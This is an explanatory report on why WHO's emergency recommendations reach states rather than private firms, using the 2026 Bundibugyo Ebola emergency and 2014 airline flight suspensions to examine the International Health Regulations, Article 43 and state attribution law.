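# International emergency recommendations addressed to states when private firms are the key actors

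## Who is a WHO emergency recommendation addressed to?

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, can declare an international health emergency and advise on how to contain it. It addresses this advice to governments, but much of the response depends on private companies. Airlines decide whether to keep flying to an affected country, ship operators decide whether to call there, and insurers decide whether to cover either. This mismatch has caused problems in outbreak responses since at least the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. An international alert system for AI emergencies would face the same problem, because companies control the models, data centres and chips.

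The Ebola emergency of 2026 is the most recent large example. On 17 May WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. At that point, WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones in the Congolese province of Ituri, plus two confirmed cases in Kampala. By 17 November the DRC had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Tedros issued the first formal recommendations on 22 May, and their wording shows whom WHO expects to act.

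### The Regulations, the declaration and the Committee

WHO's authority to issue emergency recommendations comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), a set of treaty-like rules on detecting, reporting and responding to disease that may cross borders. WHO's member states adopt the Regulations in their annual assembly, and the rules then bind every member that does not opt out in time. They bound 196 states when the assembly last amended them, in 2024. A state bound by them is called a State Party, a status that a company cannot hold.

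The formal alert under the Regulations is the public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC. To declare one, the Director-General must find that an event is extraordinary, puts other states at risk through international spread, and calls for a coordinated international response. WHO published Tedros's reasoning on each criterion. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested the outbreak was much larger than detected. Two patients who had travelled from the DRC were in intensive care in Kampala, so the virus had already crossed a border. Health authorities also needed international help to find out how far it had spread.

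The Director-General normally decides after convening an Emergency Committee, a panel of outside experts who advise on whether the event meets the definition and what to recommend. In 2026, Tedros consulted the health ministers of the two countries and declared the emergency on a Sunday, before convening the Committee on the Tuesday. He noted that no Director-General had done this before, in remarks that WHO (2026) published on 20 May. The Committee agreed with him, but the decision would have been his even if it hadn't. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) shows the usual process, in which the Committee advises and the Director-General decides. The Committee met and gave its advice on 18 August, and on 24 August the Director-General determined that the emergency continued and issued new recommendations.

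During an emergency, the WHO Director-General issues "temporary recommendations", which are time-limited advice to States Parties on health measures. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews or changes them. They are not binding, so a government does not breach the International Health Regulations merely by ignoring them. If a government goes further than WHO recommends, for example by banning flights, the Regulations call this an additional health measure. The government must give WHO its reasons if the measure seriously disrupts international traffic.

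### The wording of May 2026

WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) sorts the recommendations of 22 May by risk into separate lists for the DRC and Uganda, where laboratories had found the virus, for the states that border them, and for all other states. In a short closing list, WHO asks every State Party to report quarterly on implementation. Almost every item opens with an imperative verb, and the subject given in the heading above is always "States Parties". Only a government could carry out some of the items, such as declaring a health emergency under domestic law, negotiating security corridors or notifying WHO of cases. A private hospital or a charity might well carry out others, such as training health workers or supplying protective equipment, but WHO still addresses these to states.

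The recommendations do mention private transport companies. WHO calls them conveyance operators, meaning the person or company in charge of a ship, aircraft or other vehicle, or their agent. Wherever they appear, the government is supposed to deal with them.

| Item in the 22 May recommendations | State that WHO addresses | What an operator would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information from airlines and other operators to trace contacts | Neighbours of the DRC and Uganda | Hand over passenger data |
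| Activate contingency plans at airports and ports, involving operators | Neighbours of the DRC and Uganda | Help detect and manage sick travellers |
| Coordinate with operators on suspected cases on board | Neighbours and all other states | Alert the authorities before arrival and help identify contacts |
| Suspension of flights is not recommended | Neighbours and all other states | Keep flying, though WHO asks nobody to bring this about |

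The last row is unusual. WHO wrote that, at the time of issue, it recommended neither suspending flights nor denying entry to travellers from the affected states. The sentence does not specify who might suspend flights, but it appears in lists addressed to states, so it most naturally reads as advice to governments against flight bans. It is also weaker than a recommendation that flights continue, because it does not ask anyone to fly. An airline can therefore drop a route because its crews object or its bookings have collapsed without contradicting WHO's statement.

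The list for the DRC and Uganda also omits the line and does not mention airlines. WHO asks the two governments to screen departing travellers at airports, ports and land crossings, and to stop cases and their contacts from travelling abroad. Both measures would affect airline check-in, but the state is responsible for carrying them out.

Five days earlier, WHO had gone a little further. The advice attached to its 17 May declaration asked national authorities to work with airlines and the wider transport and tourism industries so that they "do not exceed WHO's advice on international traffic". This was still an instruction to governments, but WHO was treating an airline's own decision to stop flying as something its advice ought to influence, and it gave national authorities the job of exerting that influence. The 22 May text has no such line. Its passages on transport companies concern sick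 passengers and the people who sat near them, not whether airlines keep flying. The tone on borders changed as well. On 17 May WHO said that no country should close its borders or restrict travel and trade, and by 22 May this had become a statement of what WHO did not recommend.

WHO does write for companies in less formal documents. WHO's *Implementation of border health and international travel-related temporary recommendations* (2026), a technical note of 26 May, is intended for states without a land border with the affected areas, but it also gives operators of conveyances, airports and ports guidance on managing suspected cases, cleaning and disinfecting, and using health forms for travellers. An airline could work from it directly, though it is meant to help carry out recommendations that WHO had already addressed to governments.

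### The updates of August and November

WHO replaced the May recommendations on 24 August and again on 25 November. The August recommendations kept the May position on flights. Channel Africa's *WHO issues tougher recommendations as DRC Ebola outbreak worsens* reported that WHO still did not recommend suspending flights or closing borders with the DRC, and *WHO's new Ebola guidance puts Nigeria's readiness in focus* (Oniroyin, 2026) reported that it did not recommend suspending flights or denying entry. Uganda had by then moved from the list of affected states to the list of neighbours at high risk.

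Most of the new recommendations in August concerned measures inside the DRC. According to Channel Africa, WHO called for limits on crowding in food and entertainment venues, limits on the number of passengers on motorcycles, and health checkpoints on the roads out of affected areas. These measures reduce the income of bar owners and motorcycle drivers. WHO still addressed them to the Congolese government, and probably had no alternative, since only the government can order a bar to close.

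Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) says the November recommendations aimed to stop transmission at its source without unnecessary interference with flights and international traffic. Other countries were to take targeted measures to identify and assess travellers who might have been exposed. When WHO announced the update in advance, it again named only the Congolese government and the governments of all other States Parties as recipients. None of the news reports on the August and November updates mentions an instruction to an airline or ship operator, or says that the May line about working with airlines was repeated, but summaries that short could easily leave out either.

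### What the 2024 amendments changed

All of this took place under the Regulations as amended by member states in June 2024. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most States Parties, though the United States is among those that rejected them. They added a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency, for a communicable disease that spreads widely and threatens to overwhelm health systems. They also required each state to name a national authority to oversee implementation, created a committee of States Parties to monitor it, and expanded the provisions on fair access to vaccines and other health products.

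Under the amended Regulations, temporary recommendations still consist of measures for States Parties to implement. Tedros applied these rules in May 2026, when he found that the Ebola epidemic did not amount to a pandemic emergency, and he again addressed his recommendations to governments. The Regulations' provisions on conveyance operators also place the duty on the state.

### How advice reaches a firm

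Since WHO does not instruct companies, its advice has to travel through a state:

WHO → national government → national law or official request → firm

Nigeria's preparations show how a government can act between WHO and private firms. In May its disease control agency activated an emergency operations centre and asked all 36 states and the federal capital to prepare. It also asked public and private health facilities to separate suspected patients and report them at once, as Oniroyin reported. A private clinic in Lagos would thus have received a request from a Nigerian agency. WHO rated the risk for countries like Nigeria as low, but the agency rated the risk of an imported case as high, citing the country's airports, seaports and informal border crossings. Nigeria later had cases. A government in this position forms its own view of the danger before it asks anything of a firm, and that view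 may differ from WHO's.

A government's orders to airlines may differ enough from WHO's advice to reverse it. On 23 May, one day after the first temporary recommendations, Uganda's government suspended all flights to and from the DRC except UN and other humanitarian cargo flights, so airlines on that route could no longer choose whether to follow WHO's advice. The order appears in the Uganda Civil Aviation Authority's *S04/26 Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Disease (BUEVD) Health Measures for Entebbe International Airport* (2026). Uganda was on the one list without the line about flights, but WHO's advice of 17 May against travel restrictions was addressed to every country.

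A government can also accept the advice but fail to make it binding on firms. It can usually ground an aircraft much more easily than it can oblige a private company to fly one. The state therefore has a law to use when WHO wants something stopped, such as travel by a known contact, but may be able to do little more than ask the airline when WHO wants something to continue.

The remaining factor is the firm's own judgement. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, supported WHO's position in the 2026 Ebola outbreak. Its *Guidance Note on Ebola Disease (Bundibugyo Virus)*, dated 27 May 2026, encouraged airlines to keep up their services to and from affected areas, "consistent with their safety assessments and applicable government guidance". An airline can therefore justify stopping by citing government guidance or its own safety assessment, which it controls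 entirely. Airlines have suspended routes against WHO's advice.

### How information reaches WHO

News of a case on board an aircraft or a ship has to make the opposite journey:

firm → national authority → National IHR Focal Point → WHO

The Focal Point is the government office in each state that exchanges emergency information with WHO. Suppose a passenger falls ill on a flight into a country far from the outbreak. Under the 22 May recommendations, the crew alerts the authorities before landing, health staff assess the passenger, and the state notifies WHO immediately, even if the case is only suspected. The airline also helps identify the people who sat nearby, and the state then passes their personal details to the governments of the countries they are heading to.

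The crew can report only what it sees, and an infected passenger may well leave the aircraft unnoticed, because Bundibugyo virus takes two to 21 days to cause symptoms and the early ones look like malaria. A week later, tracing the people who sat near that passenger depends on whether the airline kept usable contact details and is willing to release them. The official who takes the crew's call may work for an airport or a transport ministry and not know that a Focal Point exists. A government may also hesitate to notify WHO because news of a case can reduce its trade and deter visitors.

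WHO can partly get around these failures because it also looks for outbreaks itself. Between 18 May and 28 August, its staff picked up 76 Ebola-related signals in 23 countries and territories, including suspected cases in travellers and reports in public sources, according to a WHO outbreak report (2026). Investigation and laboratory tests ruled out 70 of them, and the other six were real. WHO may therefore learn of an outbreak even when a firm doesn't report it. But because most signals were false, a signal is of little use until someone checks it, and verification still involved the state, since WHO shared this information with national authorities through the Focal Points.

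WHO receives less information about the flights themselves. On 22 May it asked states to report any measure they adopted that affected international traffic. This request clearly covers Uganda's suspension, but not an airline board's decision to drop the same route, because no state adopted that decision. Nothing in the recommendations obliges the airline to tell its government, or the government to tell WHO. WHO monitors travel and trade measures and verifies them where necessary, so it may learn of a cancelled route anyway, perhaps from the press or from responders who can no longer get a seat.

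## What do the Regulations require of private operators, and is a state answerable for them?

The Regulations impose few duties on companies and none about whether to operate, so an airline that drops a route need not tell WHO. The amended text, in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), contains several provisions on transport companies, but they mostly concern ships and aircraft already travelling: keeping them clean, reporting illness and letting health officials work on board.

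### What operators have to do

Article 1 limits the term "conveyance operator" to those in charge of a vehicle on an international voyage. This includes airlines and shipping lines but not insurers. If an airline has cancelled all its flights to a country, it has no aircraft on that route for the rules to apply to.

Article 24, the main provision, requires states to take "all practicable measures" to ensure that operators comply with the health measures that WHO has recommended and the state has adopted, tell travellers about those measures, and keep their vehicles free of sources of infection. A WHO recommendation therefore applies to an operator under Article 24 only once the state has adopted it. If WHO recommends screening passengers before departure and a government declines to introduce screening, an airline flying from that country has no screening measure to comply with.

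A government could not easily use Article 24 to keep flights going either. Article 1 defines a health measure as a procedure to prevent the spread of disease or contamination, which covers disinfecting a cabin but not running a scheduled flight. WHO's advice against suspending flights therefore gives the state no health measure to adopt and pass on to airlines. National law might still allow a government to order an airline to fly, but the Regulations do not require the government to do so.

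Some other provisions are worded as duties of the captain or the company itself:

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Where the state comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 28(4) | Captain, pilot or their agent | Report infectious illness or another health risk on board as early as possible before arrival | Port or airport control receives the report and must relay it to the health authority at once |
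| Article 28(5) | Captain or pilot of a suspect ship or aircraft forced to stop somewhere unplanned | Contact the nearest authority without delay | The authority decides who and what may leave the area |
| Articles 37 and 38 | Ship's master or pilot | Complete a health declaration and answer questions about health on board | The state receives the form and can waive it |
| Annex 4 | Conveyance operators | Prepare for and facilitate inspections, medical examinations and other health measures; supply information and certificates | The state asks for the information and its officials carry out or supervise the measures |

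Despite this wording, the duties depend on a state to give them effect. A captain is not a party to the Regulations, which contain no penalty for a captain who hides a sick passenger. Their dispute procedures cover disagreements between states, or between a state and WHO. In a country where treaties apply directly as domestic law, a court might hold a captain to Article 28(4) as it stands. Elsewhere, the duty binds the captain only if national law repeats it. The captain reports to the port and has no duty to WHO, so a ship can comply fully without WHO hearing of the illness.

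Even news of a temporary recommendation is supposed to reach operators indirectly. Under Article 49(6), the Director-General informs them "through States Parties and the relevant international agencies", and then makes the recommendation public.

The Regulations also give operators some protection. As a general rule, a state may not stop a ship or aircraft from calling at a port or airport for public health reasons, or refuse to let it unload. The state must warn operators of planned control measures as far in advance as possible, and it cannot hold a ship until someone pays the charges for those measures. These rules limit governments' power to stop traffic, but they do not require owners to send ships to ports they would rather avoid.

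The 2024 amendments went a little further on the movement of people and goods by requiring WHO, when it issues recommendations, to take into account, as appropriate, the need to facilitate international travel, particularly for health workers, and to maintain supply chains. This requirement applies to how WHO drafts its advice and does not entitle a stranded doctor to a seat on a commercial flight.

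The amendments commit governments to approaching private parties about vaccines and other health products. Under Article 13(9), when another state or WHO asks, a state undertakes to engage with and encourage "relevant stakeholders" in its jurisdiction to help make these products accessible. This obligation is fairly weak because it is subject to national law and available resources. The Regulations have no equivalent for transport, such as a duty to encourage airlines to maintain service to an affected country.

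### Why Article 43 does not cover an airline's own decision

Article 43 is the Regulations' main check on excessive travel restrictions. A state that goes beyond WHO's recommendations must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence and any specific WHO advice. The measure must not restrict traffic more than a reasonably available alternative that would give the same protection. Refusing entry or departure, or delaying it for more than 24 hours, generally counts as serious disruption of traffic, and the state then has 48 hours to give WHO its reasons. WHO may ask the state to reconsider, and the state must review the measure within three months.

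All of this applies to measures that a State Party takes. *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks* (Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) is a joint interpretation of Article 43 by international lawyers who specialise in global health. They concluded that the Regulations do not generally apply to the decisions of private entities, such as airline cancellations and cruise ships' itinerary changes. They also noted that such decisions can affect a state's ability to comply with Article 43.

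Suppose a single airline connects an outbreak country with one of its neighbours. If the neighbour's government bans the flights, it must explain the ban to WHO within two days, and the outbreak country can request consultations to find a solution. If the airline cancels the flights for its own reasons, the outbreak country loses the same connection, but nobody has to justify the decision or provide evidence for it, and the airline has no deadline for reconsidering it.

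This difference gives a government a reason to leave the decision to the airline. When WHO asked states to justify the measures they had taken during the West African Ebola epidemic, some replied that the measures were not "health-related" and so the Regulations did not apply. Habibi and colleagues rejected that reading. A government might avoid Article 43 more easily by quietly asking an airline to stop flying, if the law treated the suspension as the airline's own choice.

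### When a company's act counts as the state's

Whether a state is answerable for a private operator's conduct depends on attribution, the legal test of whether an act counts as the act of a state. The standard statement of the test is in the articles on state responsibility adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but international lawyers treat them as authoritative. A state is responsible only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A company's conduct is not normally attributable to any state, but the articles recognise several situations in which a state must answer for what happened.

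Under Article 4 of the Commission's articles, whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. State organs include ministries, courts, regulators, and provincial and local authorities.

Article 5 covers companies that exercise public powers under national law. The International Law Commission mentions airlines to which a state has delegated powers over immigration or quarantine. It compares them with a railway company that has police powers, which acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. By the same reasoning, an airline acts for the state when it turns away a passenger under delegated quarantine powers, but normally not when it drops a whole route.

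Under Article 8, a company's conduct is attributable to the state if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct in question. The International Court of Justice applied a strict version of this test when Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, a rebel force that the United States funded and supported. The Court held that the contras' dependence on American support did not make all their acts attributable to the United States. For that, the United States had to have effective control of the specific operations in which the alleged violations occurred. The criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control", though the Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding a different legal question.

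A state can also adopt private conduct as its own afterwards, under Article 11. Iran did so after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, when its authorities endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. Verbal approval alone is not enough, so a minister who praises an airline for suspending flights does not make the suspension an act of the state.

The test is no looser for health emergencies. According to a legal guide published by Lexology, the International Court of Justice has said that the rules of attribution do not vary with the type of wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed a special rule. The Regulations contain no such rule for transport companies.

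A state is also not answerable for an airline merely because it licensed the airline. *The Unique Link Between an Airline and a State* (2023) traces the legal tie between the two to national licensing and to agreements between states on air services. These agreements often include a test of who owns and effectively controls the airline. "Effective control" here helps to establish which country an airline belongs to, whereas in the Nicaragua case it concerned who was running a particular operation. An airline can therefore count as French for the purpose of landing rights without its decisions being acts of France.

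### Four ways a route might close

In the simplest case, a private airline suspends a route on its own initiative, perhaps because its crews refuse to fly. The suspension is not attributable to a state, because no state organ made the decision and the airline is not using public powers or following a state's instructions. The airline's home government could still be responsible if it had a duty to prevent the suspension and failed to do so. The International Law Commission gives the example of a state that fails to protect an embassy from being seized by others. Article 24 of the Regulations creates a duty of this kind for health measures on board, so a government that ignored persistently contaminated ships might be in breach. But no article requires a government to prevent an airline from withdrawing a service, and even a much broader test of attribution would not create that duty.

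An informal request is harder to classify. Suppose a transport official telephones the airline and suggests that it stop flying. The request itself is an act of the state, because the Commission's commentary treats administrative guidance to the private sector as attributable, citing trade disputes over the Japanese government's guidance to industry. Whether the suspension is also attributable depends on whether the request was in effect an instruction. The request probably was not an instruction if the airline was free to refuse and already wanted to stop, but the case for attribution is much stronger if the official hinted that the airline's licence was at risk.

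One could also argue that the government implemented a restriction by making the request, and so owed WHO an explanation under Article 43 whatever the status of the airline's decision. This seems reasonable, but the Regulations do not define what counts as implementing a measure. The outbreak country would also have to prove that the conversation took place, and the official and the airline might both prefer to describe the decision as commercial.

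International law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state, so a national carrier that cancels flights because they lose money usually acts on its own behalf. To attribute the cancellations to the state, the outbreak country would need evidence that the government used its shareholding to bring them about, for example by directing the board to vote for them. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not attribute a state oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because nobody had shown that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. Practice is not entirely uniform, however. According to Lexology, investment tribunals often consider ownership, financing and managerial influence when they apply the control test.

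If a carrier suspends service because a government ordered it to, the order is itself an act of a state organ and is therefore attributable to the state, whether or not the airline's compliance is. Uganda's suspension of flights to and from the DRC in May 2026 was such an order. If a government orders a foreign airline to stop, the state that issued the order is responsible, not the airline's home state.

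Attributing a suspension of flights to a state does not necessarily mean that the state broke the law. Article 43 allows a state to go beyond WHO's recommendations if it meets the article's conditions, so a government that ordered a suspension could defend it with evidence. If a private airline acts alone, the suspension is not attributable to the state, so the question of whether Article 43 justifies it does not arise.

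### Could the right to health make the recommendations binding?

Some lawyers have looked outside the Regulations for a way to strengthen WHO's advice. In *Creating legal effects for the WHO's International Health Regulations (2005)* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2016), the German lawyer Robert Frau considered why states had ignored the temporary recommendations during the West African Ebola epidemic. The simplest remedy would be to amend Article 1 to define recommendations as binding, but he thought states would not accept this. The 2024 amendments did not make this change.

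Frau turned instead to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a human rights treaty that binds the states that have joined it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Article 12 of the covenant recognises everyone's right to the highest attainable standard of health. States must not interfere with that right, directly or indirectly.
2. Article 2(1) requires states to work towards the covenant's rights partly through international assistance and cooperation. It does not expressly limit this obligation to people in their own territory.
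3. During an international health emergency, stopping the disease depends on international cooperation, and WHO's recommended measures are part of that assistance.
4. A state that has a duty to assist must at least avoid obstructing the assistance that others provide.
5. A state that restricts travel against a temporary recommendation does obstruct it. Because the state acts within its own territory, the argument does not require the covenant to apply abroad.
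6. The restriction therefore violates the covenant, even though the recommendation is not binding in itself.

Frau himself called the obligation to assist "rather weak" and said that its vague wording allows many interpretations. Lawyers who think that a treaty creates duties towards people abroad only if it says so expressly may also reject his reading of Article 2(1).

The third and fifth steps seem the weakest. Both equate departing from WHO's advice with obstruction, but under Article 43 a state may sometimes have good grounds to go further than WHO recommends. A ban that strands medical teams might well obstruct the response, but a short suspension that exempts humanitarian flights is much less clearly a violation of anyone's right to health. The argument may therefore succeed against particularly damaging restrictions without making every recommendation binding.

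Frau applied the argument only to restrictions that states impose. Extending it to an airline's decision requires the further claim that a state must prevent private companies from undermining the right to health in other countries. The UN committee that monitors the covenant gave this claim some support in its general comment on the right to health, which said that states should prevent third parties from violating the right abroad if they can influence those parties by legal or political means. On this view, a government that could persuade or compel its airlines to keep carrying health workers would have to try.

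But Frau's argument depends on a duty not to obstruct, and a government can satisfy that duty by lifting its ban. If the argument were applied to an airline that has stopped flying, it would require the government to make a company provide a service. The airline also probably hasn't violated anyone's right to health by withdrawing an ordinary commercial flight. Even if the government has a duty to help, it can choose other means, such as chartering an aircraft or paying for humanitarian flights. At most, the covenant might require a government to take reasonable steps when the loss of transport is seriously impeding the response, but it does not plausibly require the government to order a particular airline to reopen a particular route.

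### Reports from outside governments

The Regulations do involve private actors more directly in gathering information. Fidler (2005), in *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security*, called the 2005 text a radical break with earlier health law and wrote that the new rules "engage State and non-State actors". The older system, which began with a conference in Paris in 1851, required states to notify one another of certain diseases and to limit their restrictions on trade and travel. By 2005 it covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, the three diseases discussed at the 1851 conference.

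Involving non-state actors chiefly meant letting WHO use information from unofficial sources. Article 9 allows WHO to consider reports other than official notifications and consultations, and does not restrict who may send them, so a hospital, a newspaper or an airline's medical department could be a source. This gives WHO a legal basis for following up signals such as the 76 it picked up during the 2026 Ebola emergency.

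The state regains a central role once WHO has the report. Before acting on it, WHO must consult the state where the event is reportedly happening and try to obtain verification. Under Article 10, that state must, within 24 hours, reply or acknowledge the request and provide the public health information it has. If it refuses WHO's offer to collaborate on assessing the risk, WHO can share what it knows with other states when the danger is serious enough. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) said that WHO "may" do this, and the 2024 amendments changed the word to "should". This change makes it somewhat harder for a government to keep a serious outbreak quiet by refusing to cooperate.

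These provisions allow a company to give WHO information but do not oblige it to. A company may also have good reasons to stay silent, since reporting could anger a government whose permission it needs to operate. WHO may keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified", so a company cannot be certain that WHO would withhold its name.

Article 9 is also of limited use for finding out about cancelled flights. It concerns reports of events, which the Regulations define as a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. A sick passenger on an aircraft clearly meets this definition, but an airline's decision to stop flying meets it only if losing the route itself creates a potential for disease, for example by cutting off medical supplies.

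## Why did airlines stop flying when WHO advised against it?

Airlines stopped flying in the Ebola emergencies of 2014 and 2026 mostly because of costs and risks that WHO's advice did not address. WHO based its advice on medical risk, and in 2014 it considered the risk of catching Ebola on an aircraft very low. Airlines also had to consider whether crews would agree to go, whether countries along the way would let the aircraft land, and whether a pilot back from Uganda could still work on a flight to New York. In several cases, airlines stopped because a government had asked or ordered them to.

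### The suspensions of 2014

The West African Ebola epidemic was worst in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Emirates halted its flights to Guinea in early August 2014. It was the first major international airline to suspend a route, according to *Which airlines have been affected by Ebola?* (Geier, 2014). British Airways and Kenya Airways stopped flying to Liberia and Sierra Leone that month. According to the Associated Press's *Amid Ebola, some airlines have canceled flights*, by late August Gambia Bird had stopped flying to Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria, and four other African airlines had stopped flying to Guinea. Air France stopped flying to Freetown, Sierra Leone, at the French government's request, but kept flying to Conakry, Guinea.

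British Airways first planned to suspend flights only until the end of August. It then extended the suspension to the end of the year, and in October to the end of March 2015 (Mayer, 2014, *Halting flights to Ebola regions could threaten relief efforts, experts warn*).

Lesser-known airlines sometimes cut more seats than the big international ones. *Airlines Cut West Africa Flights, Delay Ebola Aid* (Roby, 2014) gave figures from OAG, which analyses airline schedules. In the first two weeks of August, Gambia Bird flew nearly 6,000 seats to and from Freetown and Monrovia, the Liberian capital. It then cancelled all of these flights from mid-August to the end of September. At the earlier rate, that would be nearly 18,000 seats in six weeks. British Airways cancelled a little over 4,000 seats through the end of the year.

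Brussels Airlines and Royal Air Maroc, Morocco's state-owned carrier, kept flying to all three countries. Geert Sciot, a vice president of Brussels Airlines, called this a humanitarian duty and said that WHO and other health groups had directly asked the airline's senior managers to continue (Worland 2014, *Why One Airline Flies To West Africa Despite Ebola*). WHO thus appealed to a company itself instead of waiting for a government to pass on its advice. The request had no legal force, and it was probably not the only reason the airline stayed. *Flight Bans and the Ebola Crisis* (Ferrell and Agarwal 2018) also credits the Belgian government, which supported the flights and had prepared a response plan partly with the airline.

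WHO publicly made the same appeal to the airlines that had stopped flying. Bruce Aylward, who ran its emergency operations, urged them to lift most of their restrictions and warned of "a super risk of the response effort being choked off".

### The suspensions of 2026

On 21 May, before WHO had issued any temporary recommendations, Uganda's health ministry announced a suspension of flights to and from the DRC, which took effect on 23 May, according to Xinhua's *Uganda suspends DRC flights amid efforts to prevent Ebola outbreak spillover* (2026). A national task force under the vice president had made the decision. The task force also stopped cross-border buses and a passenger ferry service for four weeks but let goods and food through.

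WHO published its recommendations on 22 May. That night Uganda Airlines, the national carrier, announced that it would cancel its flights between Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, and Kinshasa from 23 May (People Daily, *Uganda Airlines suspends Kinshasa flights over Ebola outbreak concerns*, 2026). The airline had been flying the route five times a week. On 26 May it still had no date for resuming (Liu, *Uganda Airlines Suspends Kinshasa Service From late-May 2026*, 2026).

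KLM, the Dutch airline, followed a week later, on 29 May, when it cancelled its 30 May and 1 June flights between Amsterdam and Entebbe. KLM said that Entebbe was not currently seen as an active risk zone, but that some countries had introduced entry rules for people who had recently been there, including KLM crews. Its country manager, Rukia Otema, told Nation Media Group (2026) that the suspension would last two weeks and that pilots who flew to Uganda would have to isolate for 21 days.

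The DRC government closed the airport at Bunia, the capital of Ituri, to commercial flights on 23 May and let in only medical and humanitarian aircraft, as AFP's *DR Congo reopens airport at centre of Ebola outbreak* (2026) reported. Ituri had the most cases of any province.

### Who made each decision?

The attribution test, which settles whether an act counts as a state's own, gives quite different results for these flight cancellations, even though they are all the same to a passenger.

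| Suspension | Who decided | Is it attributable to a state? |
|---|---|---|
| British Airways to Liberia and Sierra Leone, 2014 | The airline | No |
| Emirates to Guinea, 2014 | The airline, which belongs to the government of Dubai | Only if the government used its ownership to bring the suspension about |
| Air France to Freetown, 2014 | The airline, at the French government's request | The request is; the suspension is only if the airline had no real choice |
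| Kenya Airways to Liberia and Sierra Leone, 2014 | Kenya's government, according to Ferrell and Agarwal | The order is |
| Uganda Airlines to Kinshasa, 2026 | Uganda's government | The order is |
| Commercial flights at Bunia, 2026 | The DRC's government | The order is |
| KLM to Entebbe, 2026 | The airline, in response to other countries' entry rules | No, though each entry rule is an act of the state that made it |

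Air France is the hardest to classify. More than 700 of its staff had signed a petition to stop the flights, so the airline had its own reason to agree to the government's request. Ferrell and Agarwal report that the French state owned 17.6% of the company and conclude that the airline was therefore highly subject to the government's orders, but a minority shareholding does not prove that the government used it to influence the decision. Air France's continued flights to Conakry are better evidence of the government's influence. If staff pressure alone had driven the decision, the airline would probably have closed both routes, since Guinea had Ebola too. (Ferrell and Agarwal write that the government pressed the airline to leave Guinea as well, but Geier and the Associated Press both report that it was still flying there.) The government's request therefore probably made the difference,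 although that does not show that Air France was unable to refuse.

The Associated Press included Kenya Airways in its list of airlines that had suspended flights, but did not mention the Kenyan government. Ferrell and Agarwal say the government mandated the suspension. If they are right, Kenya owed WHO an explanation, and anyone relying on the list would have missed that obligation.

The same confusion arose in 2026. Uganda Airlines told passengers that it had suspended flights to Kinshasa as a precaution for the "health, safety and well-being of our passengers, crew and the wider public". *Uganda confirms three new Ebola cases, suspends flights to Kinshasa* (Kipruto, 2026) quoted the airline's notice, which did not mention the government's order of the day before. Nation Media Group later called KLM's withdrawal "a similar move". But Uganda Airlines could not lawfully have flown to Kinshasa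 on 23 May, whatever it thought of the risk, while KLM could have flown to Entebbe on 30 May. An airline's explanation for stopping flights is therefore weak evidence of who made the decision. A government may also prefer the airline's explanation because it makes the closure look commercial.

The order at Bunia was clearly an act of the Congolese state. The state may not have had to justify it to WHO, because Article 43 concerns interference with international traffic and many of the passengers were travelling within the DRC. WHO's May list for the DRC and Uganda also omitted its advice against suspending flights.

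No government told KLM to stop flying to Uganda. Brussels Airlines kept flying there under similar entry rules, so the rules left airlines some choice. KLM's suspension therefore counts as its own decision, though it would probably have kept flying if other countries had not applied these rules to its crews.

### Crews, passengers and stopovers

British Airways said it suspended flights in 2014 because of the "deteriorating" health situation and the need to keep customers, crew and ground staff safe. WHO considered transmission on board unlikely. Ebola spreads through contact with bodily fluids, and only once the infected person has symptoms, so a passenger who seems well poses little danger to others on the plane. But this addresses only the risk in flight. Crews also slept in hotels in the affected cities, and ground staff lived there. A pilot with an ordinary illness might have needed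 a hospital that was already full of Ebola patients.

Brussels Airlines reduced these risks while continuing to fly to the three countries. Its crews stopped spending the night there. Airport staff took passengers' temperatures and gave them questionnaires, crews could refuse to board anyone who looked ill, and each aircraft carried equipment for isolating a passenger who developed symptoms. This is fairly good evidence that an airline could manage the danger to staff in 2014, but not that every airline could have persuaded its staff of that. Brussels Airlines had focused on Africa for decades, and its crews may have been more willing to go than those at Air France.

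Falling demand is a weaker explanation than it first appears. In a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal in October 2014, Royal Air Maroc said its flights had become unprofitable because they were usually empty on the way out and full on the way back. The president of Emirates said that demand for flights from Asia to Africa had fallen. But Brussels Airlines carried about as many people on its routes as the year before, earned similar revenue, and had a waiting list for cargo. The obvious reason is that it had picked up passengers from the airlines that left. If all of them had stayed, each might have flown half-empty aircraft, so Brussels Airlines' bookings do not prove that the whole market was still worth serving.

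Other governments also made the flights more expensive. Brussels Airlines used to combine Conakry, Freetown and Monrovia with a stop in another African country, and sold seats to both places on the same aircraft. When neighbouring states restricted these stops, it had to fly directly from Brussels and could sell seats to only one destination on each flight. Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire closed their airports to aircraft from the affected countries. An African airline with a hub in either country would have had even fewer options, because it could not fly passengers from the affected countries to its hub for their connections.

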